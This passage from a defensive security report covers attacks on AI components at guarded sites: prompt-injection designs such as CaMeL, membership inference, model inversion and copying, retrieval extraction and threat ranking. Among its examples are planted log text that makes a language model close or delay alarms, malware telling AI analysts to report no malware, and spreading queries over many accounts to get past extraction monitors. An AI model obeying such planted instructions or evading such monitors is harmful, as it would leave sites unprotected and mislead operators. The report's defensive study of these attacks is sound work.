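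CaMeL is a design that tries to keep more of the usefulness. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which David C cites as one of the first major publications on this approach. If the engineer asks the assistant to send a supplier the document requested in their last email, CaMeL works as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the engineer's request. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the name of the document, fetch the file, and send it to the supplier.
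2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the name of the document.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each action it checks a policy, such as a rule that restricted files may go only to people who already have access to them.

Planted text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The text could still make the second model return the name of the camera schedule instead of the right document. The policy would then stop the file from leaving, since the supplier has no access to it.

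On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents that use tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Someone also has to write the policies, and a mistake in them can let data leak or block legitimate work.

The design protects actions better than it protects judgements. A planted sentence can still make a summary false, because the second model has to read the text to summarise it. A model that sorts alarms has the same problem. The site can restrict the model's answer to a number from 1 to 5, which prevents planted text from running a command, but the text may still change a 5 to a 1. As with the camera filters described earlier, it is safer to let the model raise an alarm's priority but never lower it or close the alarm.

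### Whether the flaw can be removed

David C's NCSC post argues that prompt injection may never be eliminated as completely as SQL injection can be. Language models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data, so training, filters and markers all try to impose that distinction. The post therefore treats a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted component that outsiders can trick into using its privileges for them. It advises organisations to reduce the likelihood of attacks and the damage they can do, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

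The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios as a possible answer. The improvement is striking but concerns one developer's products and one set of attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, which they are not, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3%. The model failed in 11 of the scenarios without the added safeguards, so the result depended on them. A low measured rate is compatible with David C's argument, which concerns whether anyone can guarantee a rate of zero.

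Designs such as CaMeL are a stronger reply. They assume that a model can confuse instructions with data, and guarantee only that certain actions will not follow from the confusion. David C recommends safeguards of this kind, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. They still disagree about how much useful work an agent can do within such limits, which allow it to send a file to a known supplier but not to decide whether a strange log entry is harmless.

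Protected sites employ people even though people also follow fraudulent instructions in emails. This suggests that a site can manage some risk of this kind, as it does by limiting access and using two-person rules. But an attacker may be able to rehearse on an exact copy of a language model, which is impossible with a clerk, and an agent may be able to search every file it has access to within seconds, which few clerks can do.

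## Extracting secrets from models

Planted instructions can make an assistant send data to an outsider. Someone with an ordinary account or a copy of the model file may also be able to extract secrets just by asking questions and studying the answers. The access they need depends on which secrets they want.

| What the attacker learns | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | The record's text, the model's probabilities for each word and, for the best results, the model it was built from |
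| The training text itself | Permission to prompt the model, and usually many attempts |
| An employee's face | The stored face vector, and use of the same recognition software |
| A working copy of the model | Many answers to relevant inputs |
| Documents an assistant can search | An account that can ask it questions |

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record. An attacker who holds what looks like a leaked incident report could use it to check that the report is genuine. The test relies on the model's loss for the text, which for T tokens is:

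loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the simplest attack guesses that any text with a low loss was in the training data. But some texts are easy to predict and have a low loss even if the model never trained on them. Suppose a routine safety notice has a loss of 1.0 and the incident report 1.2. A threshold of 1.1 wrongly flags the notice and misses the report. An attacker who also has the base model from before fine-tuning can compare the losses. If the base model gives 1.0 for the notice and 2.1 for the report, the large drop for the report indicates that it was in the fine-tuning data.

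Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, sharpened this comparison. They looked only at tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicted wrongly, where training can raise the right token's probability without making it the first choice. At those positions they divided the total rise in the right tokens' log-probability by the total fall. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fine-tuned on news articles. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unseen passages, the test found 99.0% of the training passages when fine-tuning had adjusted every weight, but only 17.6% when it had used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

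What a positive result means depends on how likely the attacker thought membership was beforehand. If that prior probability is π, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates:

P(member | flagged) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

For the LoRA model, a prior of 10% gives a posterior probability of 0.1 × 0.176 / (0.1 × 0.176 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 66%.

| Prior probability | After a positive test, LoRA | After a positive test, all weights adjusted |
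|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 92% |
| 1% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 9% |

An attacker who tests one plausible document learns a lot, but testing thousands of guesses yields mostly false positives unless the attacker can accept a stricter threshold.

The attack is much weaker against the original training data of large models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to make one of the strongest known attacks as effective as possible. Under normal training conditions, its AUC, the measure used in the Argonne tests, stayed below 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Some earlier successes came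 from flawed tests in which the training texts differed visibly from the texts not used in training, for example in date. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods that don't use the model can beat the published attacks on such tests.

These findings are compatible with the 99.0% figure. Pretraining a large model usually covers each of billions of web pages once, whereas fine-tuning goes over a small collection several times. Hayes and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained one model on its data ten times and the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.80. A model that a site has fine-tuned on its own reports is therefore more exposed.

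### Recovering training text and faces

Showing that a model was trained on a text is easier than extracting the text from it. Of the 1,000 passages that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. Yet even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly verbatim passages of famous books from commercial models and, in select cases, whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning on one author's work made models reproduce memorised text by unrelated authors. So a model that normally declines to recite a text may still contain it. The first study mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, so its results are weak evidence about whether an incident report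 that appeared once in the training data could be extracted.

Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to the data behind it. With face recognition, the attacker starts from a stolen vector v and looks for a picture x that the recognition model f turns into nearly the same vector:

minimise 1 − cos(f(x), v) over realistic face images x

An attacker who has a face's vector can search for an image that reproduces it. This resembles the search used for evasion, which tries to change an output instead. An image generator limits the search to plausible faces. The attacker can also run public photographs through the recognition software and use the results to train a second network that turns vectors back into faces, as *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes. According to *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order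 Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025), even part of a vector can be enough to rebuild a face, and faces rebuilt by the latest methods reliably pass verification.

Studies can set a low bar for counting a rebuilt face as a pass. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts one as a success if a different recognition model gives it a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with the real face. That threshold balances false matches against false rejections, and a secure door would normally use a higher one. The attacker would also have to get the face past a liveness check or bypass the camera and feed the image directly into the system.

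Still, storing face vectors instead of photographs does not make a site's staff anonymous. *DiffMI* (2025) points out that many people assume it does, and that a face, unlike a stolen password, cannot be replaced. The vector database needs at least as much protection as the photographs would.

### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to a model, records its answers, and trains a copy on them. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) distinguishes the copy's accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original. Someone who wants a free product needs accuracy, but an intruder cares more about fidelity because the copy has to make the same mistakes as the original.

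An attacker with a copy of a security camera's detection model can test disguises in private before approaching the site. Suppose each new jacket pattern has a 2% chance of fooling the camera. An attacker who tries one at the fence has a 98% chance of being detected. But testing 200 patterns on the copy will almost certainly turn up one that fools it. If such patterns transfer to the real camera 70% of the time, the chance of success at the fence rises to about 70%. If they transfer as badly as the attacks on commercial cars did, it is about 7%. El-Khatib and Madani (2026), in *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, make the same argument about models that detect anomalies in nuclear plants, where an attacker could test false readings offline until they found some that the model consistently missed.

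The 70% figure comes from a real experiment, though an easy one for the attacker. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, copied a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten classes with 93.9% accuracy. They made training pictures with an image generator and used the target classifier to label some of them.

| What the target returned | Copy's accuracy after 5,000 queries | Transfer of attacks after 150,000 queries |
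|---|---|---|
| A score for every class | 88.8% | 98.7% |
| Only the top label | 81.5% | 70.8% |

The copy reached 80.6% without any queries. The first 5,000 labels added less than a percentage point, so most of the copy's performance came from the generated pictures. An attacker who knows a detector's task can therefore build a fairly good copy without querying the detector.

Person detectors resemble the object detectors that Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) copied in *MEAOD*. With 10,000 queries, the copies reached roughly 65% to 85% of the originals' accuracy, even when the attacker didn't know the original's design. *MEAOD* did not test whether attacks transferred from the copies to the originals. The copying also required pictures similar to the target's training data. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), copies trained with unrelated images reached only about 35% to 40%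 accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the original medical classifier.

Coarser answers, such as labels without scores, make a model harder to copy but don't prevent it. Scores indicate which classes the model treats as similar, so a substitute model learns more from each score than from a label alone, but *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that labels can suffice with more queries. A rate limit also slows copying without preventing it. At 100 queries a day, 10,000 queries take 100 days from one account and five days from 20 accounts. The limit doesn't apply to a camera the attacker owns, which can process 10,000 queries in under 17 minutes at ten frames a second.

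Attackers can also evade monitoring by using multiple accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query can look plausible and the suspicious pattern emerges only over many. In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that looks for such patterns in each account. It caught 84% of one attack's queries when they came from a single account, but none when the attacker spread them over 100 accounts. Their own filter, which examines each query's content, caught 96.5% in both cases but also blocked 17% of legitimate queries. They designed it for intrusion detectors in energy systems but tested it on small photographs, and only against attackers who generate their queries artificially. An attacker who replays genuine network traffic would be harder to detect.

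### Documents an assistant can search

Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation instead of training a model on their documents. A search tool finds passages in the documents that are relevant to each question and adds them to the model's input. The documents aren't stored in the model's weights, but anyone who can question the model may be able to extract their contents.

A typical extraction query combines text that steers the search with a command to repeat whatever the search finds. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes one attack that used random web text to steer the search and so needed no knowledge of the collection. A later attack built new queries from passages that had already leaked, and gradually covered more of the collection. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that the attacker must both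 retrieve a document and get the model to reproduce it, since the model may decline to repeat the document or only paraphrase it. Even a paraphrase can reveal sensitive information, such as a guard schedule.

The search settings affect how many questions an attacker must ask. If a collection has 10,000 passages and each question retrieves five, an attacker needs at least 2,000 questions to see everything. At 20 passages each, 500 could be enough. *ALDEN* (2026) found that retrieving more passages increased leakage, while a stricter similarity requirement returned fewer loosely related passages. A more dependable safeguard is for the search tool to check the user's permissions before it retrieves anything, so that the model never receives a passage the user couldn't open.

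### When a model is as sensitive as its records

Access checks can't be applied to information in a model's weights. A model fine-tuned on guard schedules can't reliably answer a supervisor's questions about them while refusing a contractor's, and anyone who copies the model file can query it without limit. Deleting the original schedules doesn't remove what the model has learned. El-Khatib and Madani warn that plant models could reveal reactor load profiles, operating rhythms or patterns of equipment wear, which may be restricted or classified. They don't measure such leaks, but the results for fine-tuned models justify giving a model the same protection as the most sensitive records in its training data, unless tests show that less is enough.

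How much a stolen model reveals depends more on the source of its training data than on its subject. Spirito and Lamb trained their reactor models on a simulator of a generic plant, so stealing them would reveal little about any real plant. If the models were retrained on a real plant's readings, stealing them would reveal more about that plant.

Harmless records can also become sensitive in combination. Suppose an assistant is set to withhold the number of guards on night duty but can search everyday paperwork. The canteen prepared 16 night meals, the maintenance rota lists five people, and the control room has four. If everyone on site gets a meal and there are no other night staff, seven guards were on duty. Repeating the calculation for each night shows when the fewest guards are on duty. An assistant that searches every department's files can do all of this in one answer, and a permission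 check on each document would find nothing wrong. Keeping departments' collections separate makes such calculations harder, but it also prevents some useful answers.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record by comparing results with and without it. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

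Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, the parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise a probability by up to about 11%, at ε = 1 by a factor of up to 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of up to almost 3,000. The parameter δ allows this limit to be exceeded by a tiny amount. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

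This limits how well membership inference can work. At ε = 1, a test with a 1% false positive rate can find at most about 2.7% of the training records. A positive result would then raise the attacker's 10% prior to at most 23%, compared with 92% for the fully fine-tuned model. At ε = 8, the formula would allow the same test to find more than 99.9% of the records, so it guarantees very little, although real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

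The noise reduces accuracy. Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that their best classifier trained from scratch with ε = 8 scored 81.4% on CIFAR-10, the same set of small pictures that Shi and colleagues used in their copying experiment. The ordinary classifier in that experiment scored 93.9%, so the private one made roughly three times as many errors. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures makes the loss of accuracy considerably smaller, but the guarantee then covers only the data used for fine-tuning.

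Differential privacy protects one record at a time, so it suits an employee's medical file or badge photograph better than a patrol schedule that appears in five reports. For the schedule, the guarantee is much weaker, because the factor of 2.7 at ε = 1 grows to about 148. A routine visible across hundreds of records is the kind of pattern that the training is supposed to preserve.

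## Deciding which attacks an assessment should include

An intruder with a stolen badge doesn't need a patterned jacket to fool a camera's model, and bribing a guard or finding an unpatched server may take less effort than studying that model for months. An assessor with a limited budget therefore has to decide whether to spend any of it on attacks on learned components, and if so, which ones.

### The gradients debate

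*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case for scepticism. It argues that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that use machine learning instead of computing gradients, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial defences a low priority.

When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they reported finding no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They also studied the commercial phishing detector described earlier, which was uncertain about some 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. Most of the pages they examined were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The creators of a small subset of the rest had used tricks known for decades. According to MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on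 AI, altered logos deceived the model that checks for imitated brands, but other parts of the product still caught the sites.

Facebook's spam filter also has several layers. The first ones block mass attacks such as repeated queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. A spammer has to get past every layer and doesn't see the result immediately, so it is hard to learn from each attempt.

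Apruzzese and colleagues also complained that researchers measure the wrong resources when they assess attacks. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, and both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A count of queries leaves out the hours people spend thinking. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

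Much of this evidence concerns phishers and spammers, who attack thousands of targets and lose little when one attempt fails. A group planning a single break-in at a nuclear site with armed guards might find months of preparation worthwhile. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answered the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Some later work supports them. Researchers had reported that black-box attacks fooled image classifiers more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial cloud services, found them less effective, and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the earlier tests. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) drew the conclusion in its title, especially for detectors that change over time. *A No-Defense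 Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can neither see such a detector's gradients nor query it, and considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model more practical. The delayed-message attack described earlier is close to this, since it never queries the detector.

An attacker can also exploit the same weakness without gradients. Nasr and colleagues, who got a malicious file past Gmail, suggest that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever work best. This would probably take more attempts than using gradients, which identify the bytes that matter.

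Attackers can sometimes get white-box access too. In a 2020 exercise listed in MITRE's catalogue, a Microsoft team used a valid account to enter one of the company's internal services, then found and copied the model file and training data. The team worked out adversarial inputs offline and used them on the live service. The adversarial attack began with ordinary hacking, so an assessor who treats the two as alternatives would miss the combination. In 2025 the company Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app, including some that were encrypted on disk, by capturing them after the app had decrypted them. A camera that runs its model on board may be vulnerable to the same approach.

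### What the public record contains

The July 2026 release of MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), has 68 case studies, of which 50 are labelled exercises and 18 incidents. "Exercise" covers both demonstrations by outside researchers and tests by a product's owner, which are different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of case | Example | What an assessor can infer |
|---|---|---|
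| Crime or other hostile act | Fraud through a tax office's face recognition | Somebody found the attack worth the trouble |
| Research demonstration | The text strings that got malware past Cylance | The attack works on a real product |
| Authorised test | Microsoft's attack on its own service | The attack works for people who may have had inside help |

Not all 18 cases labelled as incidents were crimes, because one was the work of researchers who found the face recognition company Clearview AI's code repository open to anyone. Roughly half of the 18 involved manipulating a model through its inputs or training data, or copying it through its answers. In the rest, attackers broke into the software around a model, stole access to one, or used a language model as a tool for ordinary hacking. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025) also gives examples of malicious attacks on the systems that host AI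 rather than on the model.

The most expensive fraud on the list, and one of the oldest, began in 2018. Two people in China bought face photographs and identity data on a black market, used software to make the photographs blink, and fed the videos to a tax office's face recognition system through phones with a virtual camera. They collected $77 million using false invoices. MITRE calls this an adversarial attack, though nothing in its account suggests that the pair optimised anything against the model.

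Another man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California in 2020 and 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The face matcher correctly matched the two pictures, but the licence check failed to detect the forgeries.

More recent cases involve language models. In 2025 Check Point found a piece of malware containing instructions for any AI analyst to report no malware, but the instructions did not work on the models the company tested. In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through 16 million queries from about 24,000 accounts.

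No nuclear plant, laboratory or utility is named as the target in any of the 18 incidents. The closest is a 2025 campaign against Ukraine's security and defence sector. The malware used a language model to write its commands, but the attackers did not deceive a model belonging to the victim.

### Why the count is unreliable

A successful attack of this kind may look like an ordinary failure. A camera system that stores only its alarms keeps no record of the person it missed. To tell a disguise from an ordinary miss, investigators who later find a hole in the fence would need the original frames, the model version, the score for each frame and the threshold used that night. Guarded sites also have good reasons to keep such findings secret.

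Suppose n attacks succeed, the site recognises each one for what it was with probability r, and a recognised attack becomes public with probability p:

P(no public case) = (1 − r·p)ⁿ

If r is 20% and p is 10%, the public record would be empty 82% of the time after ten successful attacks, and 13% of the time after a hundred. An empty record is therefore weak evidence that a handful of attacks haven't happened, but fairly good evidence that a very large number haven't.

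The catalogue also grows for reasons that have little to do with crime. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 case studies in September 2025. Of the 35 added by July 2026, 27 were exercises, many of them by security companies, which have an interest in publishing. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) announced a website where organisations can report AI incidents. Spirito and colleagues advised nuclear regulators in 2022 to add attacks on models to their incident databases and track which attackers could carry them out.

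### The Idaho forecast so far

Eggers and Sample predicted in December 2020 that attacks on AI would probably become more frequent within three to ten years, as organisations used more AI and attackers grew more sophisticated. That period runs from the end of 2023 to the end of 2030, so almost half of it has passed.

| Date of incident in ATLAS | All incidents | Those that manipulated or copied a model |
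|---|---|---|
| 2020 or earlier | 5 | 4 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 to July 2026 | 10 | 4 |

The total has risen as forecast, but most of the growth comes from hacking the systems around models and from using models to hack. The four recent cases in the last column are a tool for faking identity checks, a group that bypassed the safeguards on image generation, the malware that failed to deceive its analysts, and the copying of Claude. The forecast remains untested in public for cameras, alarm filters and plant monitors. In 2022, Wendt made a bolder forecast that attacks would become common "soon". The public record does not support this, at least for evasion of cameras and sensors.

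### Whether cheaper expertise changes the choice

Attackers already use AI for ordinary hacking. According to MITRE, the malware in the Ukrainian campaign may have been harder to detect because a language model wrote its commands. In 2024 another group used stolen credentials to reach language models in the cloud, and set up a relay that could give other criminals access to them. In October 2026, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional hacking, added attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

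Attackers who use AI tools will not necessarily attack AI systems. Suppose it takes 60 days of skilled work to evade a site's AI camera and ten to break into its unpatched server. If AI tools make both five times faster, the work falls to 12 days and two days, and the server is still the easier target. But the camera is now within reach of a group that can put in only 20 days of work. Once the site patches the server, that group may turn to the camera.

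Automation probably saves attackers more work on purely digital attacks than on physical ones. Developers already use automated attackers to test language models against hidden instructions, and that process requires no physical steps. Someone who wants to cross a fence in patterned clothing still has to print the cloth and practise the crossing.

### Writing the attacker down

A design basis threat is too vague to test against if it specifies only that attackers "may use adversarial AI". Spirito and colleagues describe a method that starts by listing the ways to subvert a component, then derives the abilities an attacker would need for each. Six fields cover most of the important information about an attacker: goal, access, knowledge, equipment, rehearsal time and insider help.

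The two entries below are invented, and both concern the fence camera from the first section.

| Field | Small group of thieves | Well-funded saboteurs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cross the fence once and steal equipment | Reach a reactor building before guards respond |
| Access | The scene in front of the camera | The same scene, an identical camera, and a copy of the site's model |
| Knowledge | The camera's make, and published research | The model version, the alarm threshold and the number of detections needed |
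| Equipment | Clothing printed from a published design | Clothing designed for this model, and a replica of the fence |
| Rehearsal time | Two weeks, using public detectors | Six months, using the real product |
| Insider help | None | A technician at the installer who copies files |
| What to test | Published patterns, unchanged | An adaptive attack with full knowledge of the system |

A camera could pass the first test and fail the second, so the site should report both results. The entries also have to make sense together. For example, six months of rehearsal adds little if the group has nothing realistic to rehearse on.

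Attacks that rely on insider help need the most care to assess. A technician who can copy the model might also be able to switch the camera off. The saboteurs could still prefer the copy, because switching the camera off would bring a repair crew, and copying a file changes nothing at the site. But if the same technician could raise the alarm threshold without anyone noticing, the saboteurs would not need clothing designed to fool the model, and the assessor should record that simpler attack instead.

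It would be risky to assume the thieves know very little. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) draws on two meetings between nuclear security experts and AI companies. Participants expected AI models to help attackers most with choosing a target and planning. A model might combine regulatory filings, environmental statements and satellite images to work out a site's layout and perhaps the make of its security equipment. Some participants doubted that the newest models added much to older tools for sifting data. The project did not cover attacks on models inside nuclear facilities.

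### The inventory

Nuclear operators already keep lists of critical digital assets, the computers and devices whose compromise could affect safety or security. A machine-learning component can fail because of faulty data even when every device on that list works correctly. Chae, Kim and Koo (2024), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System*, therefore propose listing critical data assets as well. They work at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, which is developing a neural network to diagnose plant faults.

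The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the critical data. This method works backwards from a network's output to calculate how much each input contributed to it. Relevance was spread fairly evenly over many readings in a simulated loss of coolant, but had one sharp peak in a simulated excess demand for steam. In the second case, an attacker who falsified the right reading at the right moment could do disproportionate damage. The paper describes attacks to try next but reports no results from them.

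For a linear model, an input's share of the score is its value times its weight. In the four-measurement camera, walking rhythm contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the original shape's score, more than any other measurement, so it would be first on the list. But an analysis of clean data would leave the backdoored camera's trigger off the list. Although the trigger, an orange square, had a weight of −6, its value was 0 in every clean clip, so its contribution was also 0.

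Relevance scores also cover only the inputs in service. A fuller inventory would record, for each learned component:

- what it decides, and whether it can suppress an alarm or only add one
- the supplier, the base model and the installed version
- where the training data and labels came from, including operators' verdicts on past alarms
- who can put something in front of its sensors or into the documents it reads
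- who can query it, buy the same product or copy the model file
- which data it holds that would be sensitive if it leaked, such as face vectors
- what it logs, and how the site would work without it

Chae and colleagues exclude white-box attacks because they consider them highly unlikely for nuclear software. That is reasonable for the thieves in the table, but the saboteurs have a copy of the model. Each site should decide whether to include white-box attacks based on who can copy the model file.

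### Ranking without frequencies

Risk assessments often multiply how often an attack happens by how much harm it does. Nobody has usable figures for how often models at protected sites are attacked, and Eggers and Sample found no study that ranked the risk. An assessor can instead assume that somebody will attempt an attack, and rank the possible attacks by how much harm they would do and how easy they are to carry out.

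One workable rule is to drop any attack that no attacker in the design basis threat could carry out, then rank the rest by the worst result if the attack succeeds and nobody notices. Within each level of harm, attacks that need fewer of the following come first: an insider, a copy of the model or product, specialist skill, more than a month of preparation, and repeated attempts where guards might notice. Conventional attacks belong in the same ranking.

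| Attack on an imaginary site | Worst result | Hard requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen badge at a door that needs no PIN | Severe: an intruder enters as an employee | 0 |
| Text in a log entry makes a language model close a real alarm | Severe: nobody responds | 1 (a copy to practise on) |
| A contractor mislabels pictures before retraining | Severe: the camera ignores an intruder | 2 (an insider, preparation) |
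| Clothing designed for the camera that filters fence alarms | Severe: nobody responds | 3 (a copy, skill, preparation) |
| Repeated false alarms at one camera | Moderate: operators are slower, but other sensors work | 1 (repeated attempts) |
| Checking whether a leaked report is genuine | Minor: confirms one document | 1 (a copy of the model) |

The stolen badge comes first, as the sceptics would expect. Installing a PIN pad would prevent that attack, but the next three would still be possible.

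Many organisations score consequence and ease from 1 to 5 and multiply them. That would give a nuisance anyone can cause (1 × 5) the same score as sabotage that needs an insider (5 × 1), which is hard to justify at a nuclear plant. Counting requirements is also crude, because recruiting an insider may be harder than meeting the other four together. A site with strict vetting could count that requirement twice.

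Assessors can use published evidence to choose between attacks that otherwise seem equally worth including. Cunningham (2026) describes a filter in ATLAS that sorts techniques by maturity. MITRE marks a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, and uses "demonstrated" and "realized" for stronger evidence. The labels do not measure difficulty. MITRE rates searching journals and conference papers for details of a victim's AI as only "feasible", although anyone with access to a library can do it. A site that assessed only "realized" techniques would also leave out any attack that a capable group had kept secret.

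## Calculating and testing the effect on protection

A site can use a ranking of attacks to decide where to look first, but the ranking doesn't measure how much protection the site would lose if one of them worked. A jacket that hides an intruder from one camera may matter little where three other sensors cover the same area, but it matters a great deal where only that camera can raise an alarm early enough.

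### Interruption and effectiveness

*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from a Sandia training course, expresses a site's protection as a single number:

system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means the guards reach the intruder before the intruder has finished. Neutralisation means the guards then stop the intruder.

Whether guards can interrupt an intruder depends on time as well as detection. Vlasenko (2016) describes two basic measures: whether the shortest delay along the intruder's path is longer than the guards' response time, and how likely the site is to detect the intruder before they reach their goal. An assessor can combine the two by counting only detections that leave the guards enough time to respond.

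Suppose an intruder needs 300 seconds to get from the fence to the equipment they want to damage, and the guards need 180 seconds to respond. A camera at the fence gives the guards 120 seconds to spare. A second camera, which the intruder passes a minute later, gives them 60 seconds to spare. A sensor on the last door, 60 seconds from the equipment, alerts the guards too late to stop the intruder, even if it never misses anyone.

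With these times, delaying an alarm can do as much harm as suppressing it. If planted text makes a language model move the fence alarm down the operator's list, and the operator opens the alarm 130 seconds late, the guards have 170 seconds left for a response that takes 180.

Now suppose the fence camera detects 90% of intruders, the second camera detects 80%, and their misses are independent. Both figures include the operator's judgement of the alarm. The intruder escapes timely detection only if both cameras miss:

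P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.8) = 0.98

If the guards stop 90% of the intruders they reach in time, system effectiveness is 0.98 × 0.9, or 0.882. The table shows the effect of an attack that lowers the detection rate of one or both cameras.

| Situation | Fence camera | Second camera | Interruption | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack on the cameras | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.882 |
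| Attack on the fence camera | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.774 |
| Attack on a flaw both cameras share | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.396 |

In the second row, the fence camera loses two-thirds of its detections, but interruption falls by only 12 percentage points because the other camera still works. A similar attack on the second camera alone would reduce interruption by 6 points. An assessor who studied the cameras one at a time might therefore expect a reduction of at most 18 points, but the flaw they share reduces interruption by 54 points.

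### Shared failures

Two cameras can share a flaw because they run the same model, or because their suppliers started from the same base model or training images. The brand name may not reveal this. In *D3 and CFF for Cyber Red Teaming*, a set of slides on digital equipment for advanced reactors, de Peralta and Hutton (2026) warn that buying from different vendors does not guarantee diversity and may hide common causes of failure. Even models with separate origins can fail together, since attacks sometimes transfer between them.

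Testing each camera separately can overestimate protection when the same attack fools both. Suppose a pattern fools both cameras on half of all nights, depending on the light, and neither camera on the other half. The probability of interruption is 0.44 on the nights the pattern works and 0.98 on the others, an average of 0.71. Separate tests would find average detection rates of 0.6 and 0.5. Treating these as independent gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80, which is too high. Testers therefore have to send the same person past both cameras on the same night and record the results together.

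A detector that works differently from the cameras helps more than a third camera. In the example, the door sensor is a simple contact that no pattern can affect, but its alarm comes too late. If stronger barriers beyond the door added just over 120 seconds of delay, the alarm would come in time. With a detection rate of 0.9, the sensor would then raise the probability of interruption under the shared attack from 0.44 to 0.94.

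### What the calculation leaves out

The example treats each detector as either timely or too late, but real times vary. If the guards have 60 seconds to spare on average, and that margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, they arrive in time in only 84% of cases.

The calculation also follows only one path, while an intruder can choose among many. If another route through the site has an interruption probability of 0.90, the attack on the fence camera lowers the site's lowest interruption probability only from 0.90 to 0.86. *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2023) assessed many paths with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with randomly drawn values. Neutralisation is not really constant, because guards who arrive with seconds to spare may fight at a disadvantage.

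Assessors already use such calculations for cyber attacks. *Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system* (2023) modelled a facility based on IAEA training material and combined a physical attack with a cyber attack on one digital component of its protection system. The system's calculated effectiveness fell significantly. Assessors can use the same method for a deceived camera if somebody has measured how far the deception lowers its detection rate. Measuring this is the hard part, and published attack success rates for other products are a poor substitute.

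### What 30 successful trials show

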